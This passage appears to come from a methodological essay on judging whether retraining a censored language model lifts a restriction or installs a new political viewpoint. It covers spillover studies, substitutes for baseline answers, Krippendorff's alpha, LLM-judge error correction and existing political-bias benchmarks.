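Spillover from political training can be large. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about one subject at a time, such as crime or immigration. Training on one subject also shifted a model's stance on the others. They traced this to two sets of internal units, one that affected stance on every subject and a smaller one that mainly affected stance on a single subject.

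They then repeated the right-leaning training with the first set frozen. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of movement on the other subjects fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while the trained subject still moved. The researchers describe the improvement as about 20%, but the drop is a third. Their test prompts also told the models to write from "a leaning perspective", so ordinary questions might show less movement. Even so, the experiment shows that training can partly confine a viewpoint to the subject it covers. An edit could give a model a strong new view of Taiwan and leave its answers about taxes almost unchanged. Case A could be an example, so passing the spillover test does not show that an edit only lifted a restriction.

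Training data can shift a model's political answers even when it doesn't look political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all defensible and written in dry academic prose. An LLM judge then scored the models from 0 to 1 on ten other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. The right-leaning version moved right by an average of 0.19 and the left-leaning version moved left by 0.17. Questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious produced almost no change.

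Training on balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that such answers still carry right-leaning implications compared with the original. GPT-4.1 may have started to the left of the balanced answers, in which case learning to imitate them would pull it rightwards. Similarly, if a Chinese model favoured Beijing on the subjects it already discussed freely, training it on balanced answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan might make it less favourable on those subjects too. That would be a new viewpoint under the definition used here, even if most readers preferred it.

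Other shifts have no obvious connection to the content of the training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one version of a Qwen model to support coastal American teams and another to support southern ones. They expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Some political answers changed a great deal, but the researchers found no clear reason for the particular changes.

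In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), Kamal, Prakash and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that retraining can shift a model's political answers by accident. They trained four open models on four political and four neutral sets of text, and gave them a popular political questionnaire before and after. This produced 16 combinations of model and text set for each kind of text. On social questions, scores shifted significantly in 15 of the 16 neutral combinations and 13 of the 16 political ones. On economic questions, they shifted significantly in 11 of each.

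These counts measure how often the scores moved, but not how far or whether they moved in a consistent direction. The questionnaire also forced the models to choose from fixed options, and their choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Still, the result is a serious warning about Case B. If an edit changes a model's answers to questions it already answered, the edit did more than lift a restriction, though the additional change could be accidental damage.

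Whether spillover appears can depend on the format of the test. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model to choose lettered options on one survey topic, and its choices shifted on nearly every other topic, but its free-form answers showed no discernible change. This is not very surprising, since the training used only letters, but an evaluator who used only a questionnaire would have greatly overstated what the model's users would notice. For an edit trained on written answers, the evaluator should compare written answers.

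### Five substitutes for the comparison answer

The spillover test can miss a viewpoint that appears only in the new answers, so an evaluator also needs to estimate what the original model would have said without the restriction on questions it wouldn't answer. There are at least five ways to make this estimate, each with a different weakness.

The base model is the closest in origin to an unrestricted version of the original, because it had not yet been trained to withhold answers. But the views it expresses can vary with the style of the prompt, so text written like a newspaper article may produce a different view from text written like an encyclopedia entry. Ordinary assistant training also changes which subjects a model raises, as Peter and colleagues found with climate policy, so a difference between the base and edited models may not come from the edit. The base model may also have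 learned from censored text, and some developers never publish theirs.

The second substitute is the original model's answer in another language. A model that refuses a question in Chinese may answer it in English, and that answer comes from the same weights. But a model's stance can change with the language even when it withholds nothing, and the restriction may apply in both languages. On the ten most affected topics in CEIAS's test, official Chinese messages substantially displaced the answer 59% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. An English answer is therefore better evidence of which facts the original model knows than of the view it would have expressed in Chinese.

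Similar models that never had the restriction can answer every question, but their answers reflect their own viewpoints. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the answers. GPT-4o labelled 60 of R1's 1,200 answers in Simplified Chinese as anti-American. The comparison may be fair, but a slant shared by the two OpenAI models would have been hard to detect. An evaluator should use several models from companies in different countries, because the range of their answers will be more informative than any single answer.

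A fourth possibility is to have people agree on a reference text in advance. This works well for checking facts, but the choice of text is a political decision. In Ko's study, for example, the inherited statements called the island's state "Taiwan". When Ko replaced this with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's average score moved 0.10 to 0.33 towards the position of Taiwan's government. For the NVIDIA model, rewording the statements had a larger effect than removing refusals.

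Ko also applied the scoring rules of two earlier benchmarks, one of them his own, to the models' written answers. Of the original NVIDIA model's answers, 89 failed under at least one set of rules, but 64 of those did not assert Beijing's position. Most of those 64 only reported Beijing's claim or denied it. Ko proposes the constitution of the Republic of China as a common reference for factual questions, while admitting that it is not neutral. Taiwan's main parties might accept it, but Beijing would not. Even if everyone accepted a reference text, we could use it only to judge how good an answer was, not to find out what the original model would have said without the restriction.

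The fifth substitute is a control edit. The evaluator trains a second copy of the original model with the same settings, languages and number of examples as the real edit, but on neutral material such as geometry. The evaluator then compares how much each edit changed the answers to political questions that the original already answered. If the changes are about the same size, accidental disturbance is enough to explain the result. If several control edits shift the answers in different directions and the real edit shifts them much further in a single direction, the content of its training material is the more likely cause.

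Choosing neutral material takes care because even sports teams can have political associations. The experiment with GPT-4.1 showed that balanced political answers are also unsuitable. A control edit is the best guard against false alarms in the spillover test, but it can't supply a comparison answer, because a model trained on geometry will probably still refuse to discuss Tiananmen. Making a control edit also requires details of the real edit's training that the model's makers may not publish.

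Together, the substitutes can narrow the bounds. Suppose the base model, the English answers and several similar models each yield between 18 and 30 critical answers to the 60 withheld questions. If the original model would have fallen in that range, its unrestricted total would have been between 28% and 40%, because it also gave 10 critical answers to the other questions. The edited model's 45% is now above the range.

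In Case A, the edited model gave 35 critical answers to the withheld questions, more than any substitute did, which suggests a new viewpoint that appears only in those answers. In Case B it gave 23, which is within the substitutes' range, so the evidence of a new viewpoint comes from the other 40 questions. Both conclusions depend on the original model also falling within that range if it had been unrestricted, and it might not have if every substitute shared a slant.

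### Whether every lifting installs a frame

Some critics would say that all this effort is misplaced, because no edit can merely lift a restriction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every answer to a political question includes some facts and leaves out others.
2. To include some facts and leave out others is to frame the subject.
3. So every answer has a frame, and no answer is neutral.
4. Lifting a restriction makes a model answer where it used to withhold.
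5. So every lifting presents users with a frame that the model did not present before.
6. To present users with a new frame is to install one, so every lifting is an installation.

The first premise is true of any answer longer than a few words. The second has good support from news research but is too strong. Entman argues that reporters can follow all the rules of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not give readers a second interpretation. But he also notes that many sentences frame nothing. "The National People's Congress meets in Beijing" leaves out nearly everything about the congress without naming a problem, a cause, a wrong or a remedy. The third premise therefore holds only for questions that call for an explanation or a judgement. Most questions worth asking an edited model are of that kind, so the argument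 still holds with this correction.

Philosophers have defended something close to the third premise. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) draws on their work to argue that a moderate view is a political position and that taking no position favours the stronger side. If so, the original model's refusal wasn't neutral either. Silence about a government's conduct may well help that government, and an edit that ends the silence changes who benefits. But the paper also adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Even when two answers both have frames, one may present three competing explanations and the other only one, and an evaluator can measure that difference.

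"Neutral" also has several meanings. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes how John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and held that neutrality of effect was impossible. Every answer about Taiwan may help one side, even if its editor doesn't aim to.

The fourth premise and the fifth step hold where the original model refused to answer. Where it gave an official account, retraining replaces one framing with another, but users still see a new one.

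The argument fails at the sixth step, which treats the appearance of a frame as proof that the edit supplied it. If a court forbids a witness to speak about an accident and later withdraws the order, the witness's account will have a frame, perhaps one that blames the driver, but the court did not supply it. If a lawyer instead hands the witness a script that blames the driver, the lawyer has supplied the frame, even if the two accounts are identical word for word. An evaluator of edited models likewise has to ask where the frame came from, and can investigate this without deciding whether any answer is neutral.

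This reply assumes that the restriction hid a single answer, but different ways of removing the restriction might bring out different accounts. Editors could then choose the frame by choosing the method, without writing any of it themselves. An evaluator can test for this by lifting the restriction in several ways and comparing the answers. If they agree, there is probably one answer that the model would have given, and the distinction between lifting and installing is clear. If they disagree widely on a question, the comparison answer for that question is a range, and the evaluator can call a frame installed only when it falls outside that range.

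Perplexity trained R1 1776 on new answers, and so supplied the frames in them. But some of those frames may match what R1 would have said without the restriction, in which case the training installed no new viewpoint on those questions. An evaluator therefore can't prove installation just by showing that editors wrote the answers, and still has to compare them with the best available substitutes for R1's unrestricted answers.

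## Whether coders agree, and whether a machine can be one

In Case B, critical answers to the questions both models answered rose from 10 to 22. That result depends on how one person read 80 answers. If a second careful reader counted 15 critical answers before the edit and 17 after, most of the evidence for a new viewpoint would disappear. A claim about framing therefore needs at least two coders who apply the same codebook to the same answers without consulting each other.

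*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) sets conditions for testing whether other people could reproduce a team's coding. The coders must share written instructions and work separately, and the texts they code should be a random sample of those in the study. Another team should also be able to find similar coders. Two people who wrote the codebook together arguably fail the last condition, however well they agree.

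Training coders usually takes more than one round. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers wrote a codebook of seven frames, defined each by Entman's four functions, and looked for them in 100 articles. They agreed on 86% of their decisions in the first round and, after discussing their differences, 95% in the second. For the "global relations" frame, which covered both calls for international cooperation and calls to put the nation first, a score that corrects for chance agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.71.

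Discussion improves a codebook, but two coders can also pick up habits from it that nobody else shares. The researchers apparently coded the same 100 articles in both rounds, so part of the gain in agreement may come from decisions they had already made about particular articles. An evaluator can avoid this by having coders discuss practice answers, revising the rules, and then measuring agreement on answers the coders have not discussed.

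### Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is a poor measure because coders can agree often without reading anything. If a frame is rare, two people who mark almost everything "absent" will nearly always match. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if their marks had nothing to do with the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

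Suppose two coders read 100 answers about Taiwan and mark whether each one presents the dispute as Chinese aggression. Both mark 5 answers yes and 85 no, and they disagree about the other 10, so they agree on 90%.

Between them the coders made 200 marks. Of these, 20 are "present" (two for each of the 5 shared answers and one for each disputed answer) and 180 are "absent". If someone shuffled all 200 marks and dealt them out in pairs, about 18 of the 100 pairs would disagree. The coders disagreed on 10, which is better than chance but not by much. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, Krippendorff's formula gives alpha in one step:

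α = 1 − (n − 1)o / (n₀n₁) = 1 − (199 × 10)/(180 × 20) = 0.45

Here n is the number of marks, o is the number of disputed answers, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "absent" and "present" marks. The score is low because the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers in which at least one of them saw the frame.

Alpha depends on how common the frame is. If both coders had marked it present in 45 answers and absent in 45, alpha would have been 0.80 with the same 10 disputes. This matters when an edit makes a rare frame common. Suppose the counts for the edited model are the reverse of the original's, so that both coders mark the frame present in 85 answers and absent in 5, and disagree on 10. Alpha is then 0.45 for each model's answers but 0.80 for the two sets pooled.

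The pooled figure is high because the coders can tell the two sets apart, even though they often disagree about answers within each set. Coders could reach agreement just as high by guessing which model wrote each answer and marking it accordingly. A shift from about 10% to about 90% would still be clear despite this much disagreement, but a shift of a few points might not. Evaluators should report alpha for each model separately as well as for the pooled answers.

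Alpha also works for rating scales, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the ratings into account and 0.48 when it treated all disagreements alike. The ordered version suits stance ratings and scales such as Nous Research's 0 to 2 scale for propaganda.

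Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, an older measure that also allows for chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can rise when coders disagree systematically. In the Taiwan example, kappa is 0.44 if each coder marked the frame present in 5 of the 10 disputed answers and 0.46 if one coder did so in all 10, while alpha is the same in both cases. The difference is small enough that a published kappa is usually a fair estimate of alpha.

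### How much agreement is enough

By Krippendorff's customary standard, researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and should draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. The coders' alpha in the Taiwan example is well below 0.667.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to measure and report reliability. In 2002, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken surveyed 200 content analyses and proposed guidelines. Krippendorff (2004), in *Reliability in Content Analysis*, replied that their discussion contained numerous misconceptions about how the measures behave. Standards still vary widely. Kunjar and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.6 as reasonably reliable, while Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, argue that agreement depends on the task and that a subjective task can yield useful data at an alpha of 0.2.

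The disagreement is partly about purpose. Omar and colleagues want to know whether people share any signal that a machine could learn, and agreement of 0.2 may be enough for that. Hayes and Krippendorff want to know whether to trust conclusions drawn from the data, and they consider beating chance irrelevant to that question. Accusing a company of installing a viewpoint is serious, so 0.80 is the better standard for making the accusation, though a lower figure can justify a closer look.

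An alpha is also only an estimate. In the newspaper example, the alpha of 0.76 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 1% chance that the true figure was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80, so the data would meet a standard of 0.70 but probably not one of 0.80.

Measuring agreement on rare frames requires a large sample. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of its text-analysis software, suggests coding enough texts to expect at least five chance agreements on each code. If two coders each mark a frame present in 10% of answers, they will both mark it in the same answer by chance about 1% of the time, so they would need to code about 500 answers to expect five such agreements.

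### Coders who agree and are wrong

Agreement between coders does not show that the coding is valid, meaning that it measures what it is intended to measure. Coders who follow a rule such as "mark the frame present if the answer contains the word 'aggression'" would produce an alpha close to 1, but they would count answers that deny any aggression and miss those that describe an invasion in other words.

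A shared viewpoint can also lead coders to agree perfectly while missing a moral judgement. Two coders who take Washington's account of Taiwan for granted may read "Beijing is bullying its neighbour" as a plain description, and two who take Beijing's account for granted may read "reunification will heal the nation" the same way.

Even when the same people code both models, such a bias cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if it affects both sets of answers equally. If an edit taught a model to denounce Beijing, most of the denunciations would be in the edited model's answers, and coders who saw nothing unusual in them would miss the change they were looking for.

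The best protection against political bias is to recruit coders with opposed politics and calculate alpha both within and between the groups. If alpha is 0.85 among supporters of Taiwan's independence and also 0.85 among supporters of unification, but only 0.50 between the two groups, the coding partly reflects the coders' politics. A shift that both groups find is strong evidence. If only one group finds it, the evaluator should publish both counts, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

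Coding separate elements instead of whole frames, as Matthes and Kohring recommend, reduces the problem. People who disagree about whether an answer is "anti-China" can often agree on whether it names the Chinese government as the cause of a dispute.

### Language models as coders

Human coding is slow, and most makers of edited models have relied on LLM judges. Kunjar and colleagues tested how well programs could replace their own coders by comparing each program's labels for the seven mpox frames with the first author's. The table shows the results for five of the programs and, for comparison, the agreement between the two researchers.

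| Coder | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| Researchers, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes, a simple word-based classifier | 83% | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained on coded articles | 86% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |

The word-based classifier had higher raw agreement than GPT-OSS-20B but barely half its kappa. Most frames were absent from most articles, so a program could get high raw agreement by rarely reporting a frame. The open-weight models tended to make the opposite mistake and reported many frames that were not there. García-Ferrero and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to judge refusals, which is probably easier than recognising frames.

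Claude did slightly better than the researchers did in their first round and much worse than they did in their second. Its kappa varied widely between frames. It was 0.95 for a frame about racial disparities and the name "monkeypox", but 0.42 for one about how strongly governments should respond. The comparison somewhat favours the human coders, because the standard was the first author's labels after the two coders had discussed their differences. Newer models may do better, but they also need checking on the particular frames in a study.

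Judging political slant seems harder still. *Left, Right, or Center?* tested nine models on 12,000 news articles, divided equally among those that an outside source had labelled left, centre and right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the outside label 48% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing, and had a kappa of 0.22. The commercial models all strongly favoured the centrist label.

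The outside labels are coarse, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But a judge with this habit could easily miss an installed viewpoint. Suppose it recognises 40% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If an edit raised the true share of slanted answers from 20% to 40%, the measured share would rise only from 12% to 19%. The same study then used Gemini 3 Pro to judge summaries that models had been asked to write from the left or right, and Gemini labelled many of them centrist. Its kappa on the news articles was only about 0.21, so it may have missed a slant in some of those summaries.

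Errors in machine coding can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos took more right-wing positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. When the task was to code frames or ideology, the figure exceeded 65% with some models and prompts. The errors more often hid a real difference than produced a false one.

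These figures count a conclusion as wrong whenever it falls on the other side of the threshold for statistical significance, so some errors reflect only small differences. The models were also older than today's best. But Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Removing those texts also left near-perfect agreement on many of the tasks, which weakens their finding of no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

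Their results on deliberate misuse are more worrying for anyone reading a company's tests of its own model. The researchers could produce a difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and hide a real one in 98.1% of cases, by choosing among the available models and a handful of reworded prompts. A company could likewise try several judges and publish the most flattering result, and outsiders could not tell. Evaluators should choose the judge and write its instructions before seeing any results, then publish every version they try.

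### Tests for replacing a human coder

*AltRA-Test* gives a formal test of whether a language model can take a person's place. It needs labels from at least three people for each text. A program calculates alpha for these labels, replaces one person's label on each text with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. By default, the model passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that disagreement (1 − α) rises by less than 10%. If the people's alpha is 0.70, for example, the test must show that alpha stays above 0.67 with the model's labels.

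Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, so current models can replace human coders on many tasks. But no model passed on persuasiveness, one of the tasks closest to framing, where substituting Gemini for one person cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.06. About 100 texts were often enough for a capable model to pass.

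An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each human coder and requires it to do as well as at least half of them. That version needs the same people to label every text.

Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the human coders. In a simulation by Omar and colleagues, the human coders formed a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when the groups' views matter, which suits a study that recruits coders with opposed politics. An evaluator should also run the test separately on the original and edited models' answers, since the judge model could be a good substitute for human coders on only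 one of the two sets.

### A shift made entirely of errors

In a before-and-after study, an LLM judge's errors can look like an effect of the edit if they are more frequent on one model's answers than on the other's. Suppose a frame appears in exactly 20% of answers both before and after the edit, and the judge catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the original model's other answers, which are short, and 15% of the edited model's, which are long. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each model.

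| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain the frame | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, answers the judge catches | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms among the other 800 | 40 | 120 |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 30% |

The judge's labels show a rise of 8 percentage points, caused entirely by its own errors. A standard significance test would not reveal the problem, because chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Collecting more answers would only make the false result look more certain.

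Length alone could cause such a difference, because edited models often write more than the originals, especially where the originals were evasive. If a judge wrongly marks the frame as present in 5% of passages, it will do so at least once in about 14% of three-passage answers (1 − 0.95³).

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in a study of how follow-up prompts affect what models claim about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer had a high overall F1 score of 0.92 on 288 replies. (F1 combines the share of real cases a scorer finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% for one prompt to 33% for another. On 300 matched cases, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels,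 but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the smaller rise could be chance.

The reference labels came from another language model, so they may be wrong too. Crayton estimated the false-alarm rates from only 48 replies per prompt, and a test of whether those rates differed was inconclusive. The matched comparison, which is better evidence, puts the scorer's exaggeration at 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

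This is also a reason for caution about the study of biased chatbots by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, in which people judged 95% of the checked frame labels to be correct. That figure combines all the chatbots, so GPT-4 could have made different labeling errors on the liberal and conservative ones.

### Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

The first remedy is to have people code a random sample of answers from each model, without seeing the judge's labels. The sample must be random because one with too many difficult cases would misrepresent how well the judge performs overall. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.67 on a sample chosen to include many difficult cases.

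The evaluator can then correct the reported rates. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the rate a judge reports is the sum of the real cases it catches and its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. In the example, the correction gives (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20 for the original model and (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20 for the edited one, so the false shift disappears.

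The correction works only if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates separately on each model's answers. If the evaluator measured them on the original model's answers and applied them to both models, the edited model's corrected rate would be (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%. The shift would then appear to be 9 points, larger than before the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with real data from two models' answers to exam questions that sharing error rates between models can produce a confident finding that the less accurate model is better.

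Hand-coding enough answers to correct the machine's labels takes a lot of work. Suppose people code 100 of the edited model's answers and find the frame in 20. If the machine wrongly finds it in 12 of the other 80, its measured false-alarm rate is 15%, but the actual false-alarm rate could be between about 7% and 23%. That uncertainty alone would leave the corrected rate for the frame between about 11% and 28%. The 100 hand-coded answers would give much the same range, 12% to 28%, without any machine labels. With 500 hand-coded answers, the corrected range would narrow to about 16% to 24%.

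When Crayton corrected another comparison, the scorer's difference of 11.3 points fell to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which includes zero. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Corrections also reduced false findings, but the share of real differences missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. Failing to find a shift after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the edit gave the model no new viewpoint.

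Fiedler's simulations favour a method that starts from the hand-coded rate for each model and uses the judge's labels only to adjust it. An evaluator with a small budget could use that method, or hand-code a few hundred answers from each model and leave the judge out.

The evaluator can also make the judge's errors more equal in the first place by having it label passages of similar length, then comparing the share of passages that contain the frame. The evaluator can instead ask both models for answers of about 150 words. This removes most of the difference in length, but it may change what the answers include.

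Using several LLM judges is a weaker safeguard than it appears. For each of seven sets of texts, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 12 errors that a specialised scoring model had made with high confidence and checked whether three LLM judges made them too. On six of the sets, the judges repeated the error in 30 to 36 of their 36 verdicts, compared with about 14 to 20 predicted by a baseline. Some of these may not have been errors, since some of the "correct" scores were rounded averages from two people who had disagreed. Even so, agreement among three judges may be little better evidence than a single judge's verdict.

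Judges from companies in different countries are more likely to have different political blind spots. If a Chinese model and an American model both find that an edit increased blame of Beijing, the finding is less likely to come from a national slant in one judge. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and o3, the two judges in *R1dacted*, doesn't make such a slant less likely, because both are OpenAI models. Hand-coded samples are still needed even with judges from different countries, which may have been trained on much of the same text and may both give more false alarms on long answers.

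For the tests described earlier, no maker reported separate error rates for the judge on the original and edited models. Nous Research came closest to checking its judge, with 25 prompts that staff graded by hand. A check of that size can expose a badly written rule, but it cannot show that the judge's error rates are similar on both models. Even if a judge gave no false alarms on 25 answers, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

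## What current tests of political bias can detect

An evaluator may be able to adapt an existing test. Researchers, AI companies and the US government have published tests of political bias in language models, some with thousands of prompts, and anyone could run one on a model before and after an edit. To reveal a new viewpoint, the test should score refusals separately from stance, so that a model doesn't appear to change its politics just because it answers more questions. It should also measure how the model frames issues and what it emphasizes, and compare the model with its earlier version. None of the tests discussed here does all of this, though some would need only small changes.

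### Questionnaires and combined indices

Early studies mostly gave models questionnaires. In the Political Compass Test, for instance, a model rates how far it agrees with a series of statements and receives an economic score and a social score. An answer such as "agree" expresses a stance but doesn't show how the model would frame the issue or in what order it would raise topics. The format also has no good way to record a refusal.

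Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three questionnaires with three other methods, all mainly about American politics. He tested 20 conversational models, six base models, and two models that had been further trained, one to lean left and the other to lean right.

One of Rozado's methods comes from research on slant in the news. For each party in Congress, he collected 1,000 two-word phrases that its members used much more than the other party's members did. Democrats favoured phrases such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans favoured phrases such as "tax increases" and "religious freedom". He then measured whether the frequencies of these phrases in a model's writing were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. When he applied the measure to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results had a correlation of 0.80 with outside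 ratings of the outlets' slant. The measure partly captures frames and salience, because a writer who often mentions gun violence has chosen to stress that problem.

For the other two methods, GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures. The conversational models leaned left on average by all four methods. The two deliberately trained models scored on the expected sides, although the right-wing one used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. This is good evidence that such tests can detect an installed viewpoint, at least a strong one.

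The base models scored near the centre on the questionnaires but slightly to the left on the other methods. Rozado suspects that the models' incoherent answers blurred the questionnaire scores. An edit that made a model less coherent could likewise move its score towards the centre, and whoever made the edit might mistake the damage for neutrality.

Rozado combined the four results into an index. He converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean across models, and averaged the four. This index is reasonable for ranking models but poor for examining an edit. If a model moved one standard deviation left in its phrases and the same distance right in its treatment of politicians, its index would not change. The index also has no separate score for refusals. On the questionnaires, Rozado's software flagged refusals as invalid, along with incoherent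 replies, so a model that refused less after an edit could receive a new score just because more of its answers counted.

Refusals can also inflate a combined bias score. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave R1 the highest composite bias score of six models, with a cluster of results between 0.5 and 0.7. The study attributes these unusual results to selective censorship and notes that R1's ready-made replies scored low for staying on topic. An edit that removed those replies would probably lower R1's bias score, whatever viewpoint the new replies expressed.

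### Sixty issues in two languages

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured stance in the kind of text people ask models to write. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 60 issues, 30 about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. The issues include Tibet, TikTok's Chinese ownership, American gun violence and the US plan to annex Greenland. They inserted each issue into 100 templates from IssueBench, an earlier collection of prompts, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". Using three framings of each issue and two languages, they produced 36,000 prompts.

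Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3) answered every prompt. The published counts suggest that the main results are based on 12,000 responses per model, the number a single framing would produce.

Each response received one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. Two trained annotators per language labelled 250 English and 250 Chinese responses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.772 for English and 0.761 for Chinese. Lim and Röttger call this agreement strong, but by Krippendorff's own standard these values support only tentative conclusions. The researchers compared six LLM judges with the human labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average F1 score across the six labels, at 0.813. Mistral Medium 3 was next at 0.793, and the weakest judge scored 0.627. They report the judge's accuracy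 for each language but not for each tested model, so some differences between models could come from the judge's errors.

All four models wrote more favourably about China when prompted in Chinese. On Chinese issues, the share of "only pro" responses rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese for DeepSeek, from 6.3% to 29.5% for Qwen, from 6.0% to 22.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama. Osmonbekov (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, so a shift towards Beijing when prompted in Chinese is not a sign that a model's developer is Chinese.

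On American issues, the share of critical responses ("mostly con" or "only con") rose from 19% to 30% for both Chinese models when the prompt was in Chinese, but fell slightly for both American ones. Lim and Röttger's summary that Chinese prompts "disfavor the U.S." therefore fits the overall figures for only two of their four models.

By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin to over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Most of the answers were refusals or official accounts. Language may matter less where a restriction is strict, and the chatbots may have had filters that downloadable models lack. An edit could therefore make a model's answers vary more by language simply by removing stock answers that had been the same in every language.

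### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Lim and Röttger summarised these shifts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. For each label, let *p* be its share of one set of responses, *q* its share of the other, and *m* the average of *p* and *q*. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is measured in bits. It ranges from 0, when each label makes up the same share of both sets of responses, to 1, when the two sets have no labels in common. Suppose someone picks one of the sets by tossing a coin, draws a response from it at random and reveals only the label. The JSD is the average amount of information the label gives about which set the response came from.

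The average JSD was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Lim and Röttger conclude that language matters more than a model's origin. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but it is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and results on individual issues vary much more than that. On "Chinese foreign influence campaigns", the effect was 0.348 for language and 0.104 for origin. On the treatment of Uyghurs, it was 0.172 for language and 0.467 for origin.

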